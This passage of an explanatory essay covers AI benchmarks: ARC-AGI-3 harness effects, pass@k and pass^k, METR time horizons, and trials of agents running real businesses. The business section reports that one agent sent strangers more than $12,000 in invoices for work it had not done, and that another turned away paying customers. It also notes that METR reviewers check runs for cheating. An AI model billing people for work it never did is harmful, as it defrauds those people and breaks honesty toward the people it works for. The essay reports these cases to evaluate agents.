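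Even the Hanoi limit depended on the procedure the models followed. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, told the small model GPT-4.1 mini which strategy to follow, and had several copies vote on each move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The model and the voting software achieved this together, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could write out the solution in one go.

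### ARC-AGI-3 and its score

The harness can matter even more in a task with hundreds of steps. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. In each game, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal and must work them out by playing. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

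There are 135 games, including 25 public ones that anyone can play. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and keeps the other 55 for its competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score rewards economy. For each level that the model completes, it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by a middle-ranked person among those who finished the level. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. A model that takes more than five times as many actions as the human baseline has to stop. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A cap keeps fast play on a few levels from making up for unfinished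 ones.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that finishes three of five levels and takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 10% for the game, but so does a model that finishes all five levels and takes about 3.2 times as many actions. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so 100% does not represent average human performance.

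### Three diagnoses from May 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Two newer models scored lower that spring, GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports these two scores and describes three ways the models failed. ARC Prize found these failures by writing down a winning strategy for each public game, having other models compare it with the two models' moves and reasoning, and checking the findings by hand.

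The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key turned a container and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container and then pour to copy the picture in the corner of the screen.

The models also treated new games as old ones. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which a player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its actions on moves that make sense only in Breakout.

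Finally, a model could pass a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions by relying on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets.

These are good descriptions of what happened, but they don't establish the cause. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is also less direct than it looks, because the standard runs didn't include its reasoning. ARC Prize instead analyzed new runs, done in a different mode that asked the model to explain itself. Finding out whether a model or its harness is responsible requires changing one while keeping the other the same.

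### The same model with two settings changed

OpenAI ran such a test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 29 July 2026) describes two features of ARC Prize's harness that left the model with very little memory.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it acts, and the harness discarded that reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model also lost its early observations.

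OpenAI kept the model and changed both settings. It retained the private reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long, a step called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

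OpenAI sells the model and ran the test itself, on games that anyone can study. But the test used the same general settings as ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, and these settings contain no hints about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if all customers can use them.

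The claim in that headline is less reliable than the experiment. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games, run with OpenAI's harness, with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games, run with ARC Prize's harness. The two sets of games also differ in difficulty, but ARC Prize calls the public games easier in its technical report and harder in its testing policy.

Poor memory could explain part of what ARC Prize saw in May, such as the failure to build on earlier levels. It can't explain the teleporting mistake, because Opus 4.7 retained its false theory. OpenAI's comparison covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5's score would have tripled.

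An earlier experiment suggests that older models had problems that a better harness couldn't fix. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its own history with short programs. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but that the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the grid and send valid moves, so problems with those didn't cause its 0% on the first game. However, the Duke researchers designed their harness around three public games, so it may have suited some games much better than others.

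### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran the comparison itself, on the semi-private games. Its standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write in its visible replies. The "provider adapter" instead uses the memory features of the model's own developer. For GPT-6 Astra, that meant keeping the private reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and approximate cost at each level of reasoning effort:

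| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

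The model scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. It also cost less to run with the adapter at every setting, presumably because it no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be due to chance.

Oddly, Astra scored twice as high on the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference, and with one run per setting, it could be due to chance. A tester could test the first explanation by asking the model at low effort to copy its main conclusions into every reply.

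With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game.

Pairs of scores for newer models were available by early December. The standard scores in this table, except GPT-6 Astra's, come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

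| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% is most likely an adapter score, but its source, ARC Prize's *Results*, doesn't show which harness was used. In that list, which covers scores up to 20 November, GPT-6.2 has 100.00% and Gemini 4 Argon has 97.46%, both of which match their adapter scores. But the 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column is its standard score, so anyone who compares the scores in that column will overestimate how much the models improved.

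The list still includes weak results, such as 2.55% for Inkling 2 Small, released in November, and 10.05% for Grok 4.7, released in September. Without a label for the harness, a reader can't tell whether these models struggle with unfamiliar games or mainly with poor memory.

### What better models explain and what the harness explains

OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9% score, and many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As Constantin pointed out, the two scores come from different harnesses. The 92.1-point difference therefore reflects changes in both the model and the harness, but we can roughly estimate the effect of each from the published scores.

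With the standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra raised the score by 54.9 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Switching Astra to the adapter added the other 37.2 points. The split is different if the harness changes first. OpenAI's two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. If they had added the same on the semi-private games, that model would have scored 32.8%, and the change of model would account for the remaining 67.1 points. In either order, the better model accounts for more than half of the rise, and the harness accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths.

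The effect of the harness depends on the model, so there is no single correct way to split the result between them. Remembering its attempts helps a model a lot if it can work out a game's rules but forgets them, and helps little if it can't work them out. Once a model scores 99.9%, it has almost no room to improve.

Calling a newer model "better" also leaves open whether it reasons better or was trained on similar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below Opus 4.8 on one Witness game that combined rules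 in an unusual way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single game could be an exception, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Some of the gain therefore carried over to other games, and some may be specific to ARC-AGI-3.

Changes to the standard test also make scores harder to compare over time. A thread by ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, links to a new default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry information forward. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% predates that test, so the rise to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% may be partly due to the prompt.

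The model's contribution is even harder to isolate in entries to ARC Prize's competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran on one graphics card without internet access. The system tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files, which remained available when the model's working memory filled up. This fits OpenAI's finding that memory matters. But Frieder also compressed the model, retrained it and built the software for this contest, and credits the score to many choices together. The score is therefore good evidence that such a system can play the games, but we can infer little from it about the model alone.

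### A common harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal harness lets it compare all models on the same terms. The interface contains all the information needed to solve each game, and the model decides what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should manage under those conditions. The common harness also limits how much human effort can raise a score. Without it, a developer could tune its software to the games, which wouldn't help a buyer with a different task. Outsiders can also read a model's visible notes, whereas the reasoning that the adapter preserves for Astra is hidden even from ARC Prize.

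OpenAI argues that customers never use its models the way this test does, with their earlier reasoning deleted. The company trains them to work with that reasoning available, and both ChatGPT and its coding tool keep it. The human testers also kept their memories between moves, so the adapter arguably makes the conditions for people and models more alike.

A common harness isn't necessarily neutral, either. In the December results, moving to the adapter raised Claude Fable 5.2's score by about 16 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by nearly 48. The two models are practically tied when they use their developers' memory features, so much of the large gap between them in the standard harness may come from how well they perform without those features. That difference could matter to a buyer whose software discards a model's reasoning, but much less to everyone else.

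The developer's general settings are the right test of a claim that a model *can't* do something, because success under them disproves the claim. The common harness is more useful for ranking models that will all run in the same simple software. Neither score should ever be used in place of the other. ARC Prize now reports both, which Chollet considers acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clear.

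### A checklist for a reported failure

These checks apply to a failure from someone else's report as well as one's own test. They run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. **Solve the failed item without looking at the answer key.** Ask a second person to do the same. If two careful people reach different answers, the item can't count against the model. When the tester has added a distraction, those people should see it too.

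2. **Pass a correct answer through the grader.** This catches wrong keys, rigid formats and the kind of over-strict tests that spoiled many coding items. If nobody can produce a correct answer, the item may have none.

3. **Work out how long a correct answer is.** Compare its length with the limit on the reply, and leave room for the reasoning that comes before it. Then count how many failed replies were empty, cut off or refusals, and report those separately from wrong answers.

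4. **Read exactly what the model received late in the run.** The opening prompt may look fine while the input at step 200 lacks the early moves, the model's own plans or even the instructions. A person who gets only that input and can't continue has found a fault in the harness.

5. **Find one success through the same interface.** A different model will do, or the same model on an easier item. If nothing ever succeeds, the picture format or the commands may be at fault. *DiG-bench* (2026) has another way to test for trouble with pictures: its makers rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as they could in short strings of text. They couldn't make exact copies, because some of the puzzles are about space, so a gap between the two versions would only be a rough measure.

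6. **Repeat the failed item under unchanged conditions.** Only then can a later success count as the effect of a new setting. A model that passes one time in four will often appear to have been "fixed" by a change that did nothing.

7. **Switch on the developer's general settings one at a time.** Keep the model, items and limits the same. OpenAI's headline comparison changed two settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Log any tools, such as the ability to run code, because success with them belongs to the model and the tools together.

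8. **Try the part that supposedly failed on its own.** If the claim is that a model can't infer rules, tell it the rules and see whether it can play. A model that still loses has a problem with planning or with the controls. If it wins, the original diagnosis gains support.

9. **Run the newest version of the model before using the present tense.** GPT-5.5's 0.43% was an accurate report in May 2026. By September, a sentence that began "OpenAI's models can't" and cited it would have been wrong under both harnesses.

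## Measuring repeated success and long tasks

A failure that remains after all of these checks may still occur only some of the time. An average over single attempts doesn't show whether a model occasionally fails on any item or always fails on the same ones, and these two limits matter to different users.

### pass@k and pass^k

To tell occasional failures from constant ones, a tester runs each item several times. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model passes an item with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then for that item:

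pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The tester works these out for each item and then averages over the benchmark. Doing it in the other order, by averaging p first, would erase the difference between these two models:

| Measure | Model A passes every item 90% of the time | Model B always passes nine items in ten and never the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average over single attempts | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
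| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Chance of passing ten items, including B's bad one, once each | 35% | 0% |

Model A suits a programmer whose tests catch wrong answers, because another attempt will probably work. If a developer reports only the best of many attempts, A will look nearly perfect. Model B suits a company that handles the same few kinds of request thousands of times without checking the results, as long as the company can recognize the one kind in ten that B fails and send it to a person. Despite its high pass^8, B would never complete all ten kinds for someone who needs them done every day.

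In practice nobody knows p, so testers estimate both measures from n attempts, of which c succeeded. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, while pass@8 is 100%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is probably too low, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. With ten trials, the formula can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. It is right on average, but a tester needs many items, or many more than k attempts, for a reliable estimate. Raising the observed success rate, c/n, to the power k instead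 gives estimates that are too high on average.

### How consistent agents are

Real models fall between A and B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The broadest study of consistency is from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the team used only the 26 tasks left after other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. For each task, they took the share p of runs that succeeded and calculated:

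outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

A task that a model always passes or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it passes half the time counts as 0. Model A would score 0.64 and model B would score 1.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. A wider reliability score, which also covers factors such as how well a model handles rewording and how accurate its stated confidence is, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, mostly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. A simpler possible explanation is that, under the formula used, a weak model can score high by failing the same tasks every time. The scores also come from only five runs, so a model with a 50% chance of passing each run would still score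 about 0.2.

Model B would be much more useful if people could use its confidence to catch the tenth item. The Princeton team asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models' ratings matched their average success rate more closely than earlier models' ratings did. On GAIA, however, the ratings were no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models they were worse.

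The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, includes GPT-6 Astra and gives each agent three attempts per task. On one group of tasks, Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, meaning it passed each task on all three attempts or on none. On the hardest group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 11.1%. The same failures recurred in that group, so retrying would do little to fix them.

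### Errors over many steps

A long task adds a second kind of repetition, because the agent has to get many steps right within one attempt. Suppose each step succeeds with probability s, the steps fail independently, and nothing ever repairs a mistake. The chance of finishing n steps is then:

success = sⁿ

An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step, or a tenth as many errors.

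One way real agents differ from this model is that they notice and fix some of their errors. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and it finishes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues tested one kind of recovery by making tools time out or return errors with a probability of 20%, and most models coped well. But an error message makes the problem obvious, and an agent that has misread its instructions doesn't get one.

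Errors also come in clusters. An agent might understand a 100-step task in 90% of its runs and make no mistakes, but misread it in the other 10% and get a tenth of the steps wrong. Its average success per step is still 99%, but it finishes the task 90% of the time, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. One early mistake can also cause a cluster by spoiling everything after it, as when Claude Opus 4.7 kept acting on a false theory in an ARC-AGI-3 game.

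An agent that makes occasional mistakes at scattered points in a task suits a job with checkpoints, where someone can verify the work so far and restart from the last good step. An agent that sometimes misreads the task suits an overnight job if a person reads its plan before going home. A buyer can't distinguish these two kinds of agent from a score for single steps, so someone has to run the long tasks.

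### METR's time horizon

METR has the best-known measure of how long a task models can handle. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Then an agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve for the chance p that the model succeeds on a task of length t:

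p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gets the horizon for any other success rate from the same curve:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 4 hours and the 99% horizon is under 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

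The horizon measures a task's difficulty in human hours, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human hours come from professionals who had never seen the project before. Most of the tasks are software, machine learning and security problems that a program can grade.

#### The estimates in 2026

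GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, reached roughly 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos.

The warning came from a shortage of long tasks. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and the latest models failed few tasks of any length. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% beyond the length of those tasks, and a few results can move the crossing point a long way. Some tasks also lack reliable human times, so METR uses expert estimates for them.

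*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence with a new suite that has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, METR had estimated six and a half months for its whole record since 2019. If the work-week figure is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figure, models still fail half their attempts at such tasks.

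Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

#### How firm the numbers are

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

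The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

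How well benchmark horizons apply to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those two companies measured on their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Extrapolation errors and the different mix of tasks could explain some of the gap, but its size is still a good reason not to plan a real project around a benchmark horizon.

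### Complete jobs

Another approach is to skip the curve and give models whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects, worth about $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs, which helped build the index, reports 94.4% agreement.

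When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met the professional's standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, The Decoder reports, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The top score rose more than sixfold in about nine months, but about five in six projects still fell below the standard. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may well do better.

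A high score wouldn't mean that a model could replace the freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much of a real job consists of finding out what the client wants. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

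#### Fifteen small businesses

Running a business tests models further because customers decide the outcome. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs let three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting and email. The models could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. The ranges below come from the per-business results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

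| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Andon Labs ranks the models by profit, so Astra won without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. A model that did nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill. Sales are more informative. Claude Fable 5.2 took in $697.91, mostly from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programs. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15 and the largest loss. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been about $128, so five businesses per model are too few to rank Fable above Neon with confidence.

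Fable turned 1.7% of its advertising clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical shop run by people. This is the closest thing to a human comparison, but those shops sell other things and have had longer to improve. No person received $1,000 and 77 hours under the same rules, and many new businesses run by people would also have lost money by the fourth day. The trial shows that these models did not make a quick profit, but not that they did worse than a beginner would have.

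Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make money. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, and Meta's Muse put itself to sleep for over 40 hours straight. The later trial used newer models, more money and stricter rules, so the increase from no revenue to $826 doesn't measure how much models improved in three months.

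Models look far more capable in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending machine business with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The test measures whether a model stays organized for a long time. A real business also has to find customers who have never heard of it, and most of the businesses in the November trial found none.

### People are inconsistent too

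A model with a pass^8 of 43% might be no less reliable than the employee it would replace, since a person who does the same task eight times may also slip once. The human figures in these studies aren't enough to tell. The Remote Labor Index uses one professional's finished work as the standard and doesn't measure how often other professionals would meet it. METR's task lengths are averages over successful attempts only, so they leave out how often people fail.

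A matched human baseline would need people who do the kind of work being tested for a living, with the same instructions, tools and time limit as the model. Graders should not know whether a person or the model did the work, and abandoned attempts have to count as failures. Each person would also have to do each kind of task several times. People remember earlier attempts, so later ones should use controlled variations of the task, and the model should get the same variations.

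Each person's results have to be kept separate. If ten people try an item once and nine pass, each of them may succeed 90% of the time, or one of them may lack the skill. The same ambiguity arises with models A and B, and only repeated attempts can resolve it.

Even a model that matched people on pass^8 could pose a different risk. If a company replaces fifty employees with fifty copies of one model, a mistake that one copy makes every time will appear in the work of all fifty. A copy asked to check the others may miss the mistake because it has the same weakness.

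## Which failures on easy tasks current models still show

Some of the weaknesses that copies of a model share show up on tasks that most people find easy, such as reading a clock or noticing that a question makes no sense. Reports of these failures spread widely, and people keep repeating them long after newer models have come out. In two of the nine cases below, the best models now do at least as well as people. In most of the others, the latest result dates from before autumn 2026, so it doesn't show how current models would do.

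### A survey of reported failures

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, February 2026) sorts reported failures by type of reasoning and by type of failure. The reasoning can be embodied (about the physical world), informal (everyday and social judgment) or formal (logic, mathematics and code). The types of failure are fundamental failures, which come from how models are built and trained, and affect many tasks; limitations, which affect one area, such as working out what other people believe; and robustness issues, in which an apparent skill breaks down when someone changes the question slightly.

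The categories overlap. For example, Song and colleagues call weak working memory fundamental but add that it often appears as a robustness issue. Calling a failure fundamental is also a guess about its cause, and the guess is wrong if the failure disappears in a newer model with the same basic design.

Much of the survey's evidence is also old. Its discussion of social reasoning covers GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini, all released in 2024 or earlier. The survey is useful for choosing what to test, but it is weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra gets wrong.

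### The record by type of task

Two tests have run long enough to show a trend. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* shows a model an analog clock and asks it to read the time, add or subtract time, turn one of the hands or convert the time to another time zone. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a test of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions.

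The other tests with scores are newer. Wunderlich asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as stated for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests factual knowledge and whether models make up answers. *EnigmaForge* (2026) describes story worlds with a problem to solve that the prompt never states. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, covers simple pictures, including some of coffee mugs.

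In the table, "repaired" means the best models do at least as well as people, and "reduced" means scores have risen but a clear weakness remains. "Persisting" would mean models from autumn 2026 do about as badly as the first ones tested. "Not retested" means we have no later score to compare, and a dash marks a missing figure. The examples for long texts, unknown facts and other people's beliefs are invented.

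| Task and example | People | Early score | Latest score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks: what time does this clock show? | 90.1% | 13.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 50.1%, GPT-5.4, April 2026 | Reduced |
| Simple pictures: list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign | 90.8% | – | 96% to 98%, five best models, November 2026 (includes text questions) | Repaired for single attempts |
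| Long texts: a stock list changes 40 times, so how many red pens are left? | – | – | – | Not retested |
| Trick questions: SimpleBench | 83.7% | 41.7%, o1-preview, 2024 | 86.6%, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Repaired |
| Car wash: should I walk or drive? | 71.5% | 20% of runs, 53 models, early 2026 | 11 of 51 runs clearly right, May 2026 | Not retested since May |
| Impossible requests: plan how to carry water in a slotted spoon | – | 54.8%, Claude Opus 4.7, July 2026 | The same | Not retested |
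| Unknown facts: who came fourth in a village race in 1931? | – | 33 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 40 points, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Reduced on a combined score |
| Other people's beliefs: a box marked "candles" holds pencils, so what does someone who hasn't opened it expect to find? | – | GPT-4 struggled | o1-mini could solve many standard tests | Not retested |
| Stories with an unstated problem: find it and act | – | 80.1%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same | Not retested |

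### Trick questions and the car wash

In an early version of the SimpleBench leaderboard, o1-preview scored 41.7%, far below the human score of 83.7%. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 76.4% and Claude Fable 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, warns that it could not recheck these figures, but its score for Fable 5 matches the one on SimpleBench's site.

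The human score of 83.7% comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions. With only 225 answers, chance alone gives a margin of error of about five points either way, so the newest models' scores can't be distinguished from the human score. The models' standard prompt also includes the instruction to "always pick the most realistic answer", which warns them not to take a question at face value. Users don't give this warning when they ask everyday questions.

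The car wash question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash to wash your car. The answer takes one step of reasoning, since the car has to be there. Wunderlich, who works at the AI company Opper, asked 53 models the question ten times each. Five of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive". GPT-5 answered "drive" in seven of its ten runs, which Wunderlich calls about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so the 71.5% doesn't show how reliable any one person is.

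Some of the right answers were accidents. In the first run, Perplexity's model Sonar correctly answered that the user should drive, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In ten further runs, it made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk.

In May 2026, chorrocks scored 51 new runs in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. Of these, 11 clearly passed, 21 failed and 19 fell in between. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong reply word for word. The models may have learned it from shared training material, or the service may have sent all four requests to one model.

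The question is now too well known to be a good test. When Opper later posed a version of it, the reply from Sonar Pro, which can search the web, mentioned the "AI car wash test" and explained why models fail it.

Wu and colleagues' impossible requests are less familiar. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of them, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and the weakest of the 12 models in 8.8%. The team kept requests because a model had failed them, and warns that the rates don't show how often this happens in everyday use. Some failures are also milder than they sound. In 44.0% of cases, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then produced a plan anyway, which wastes the user's time but still warns them.

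### Clocks

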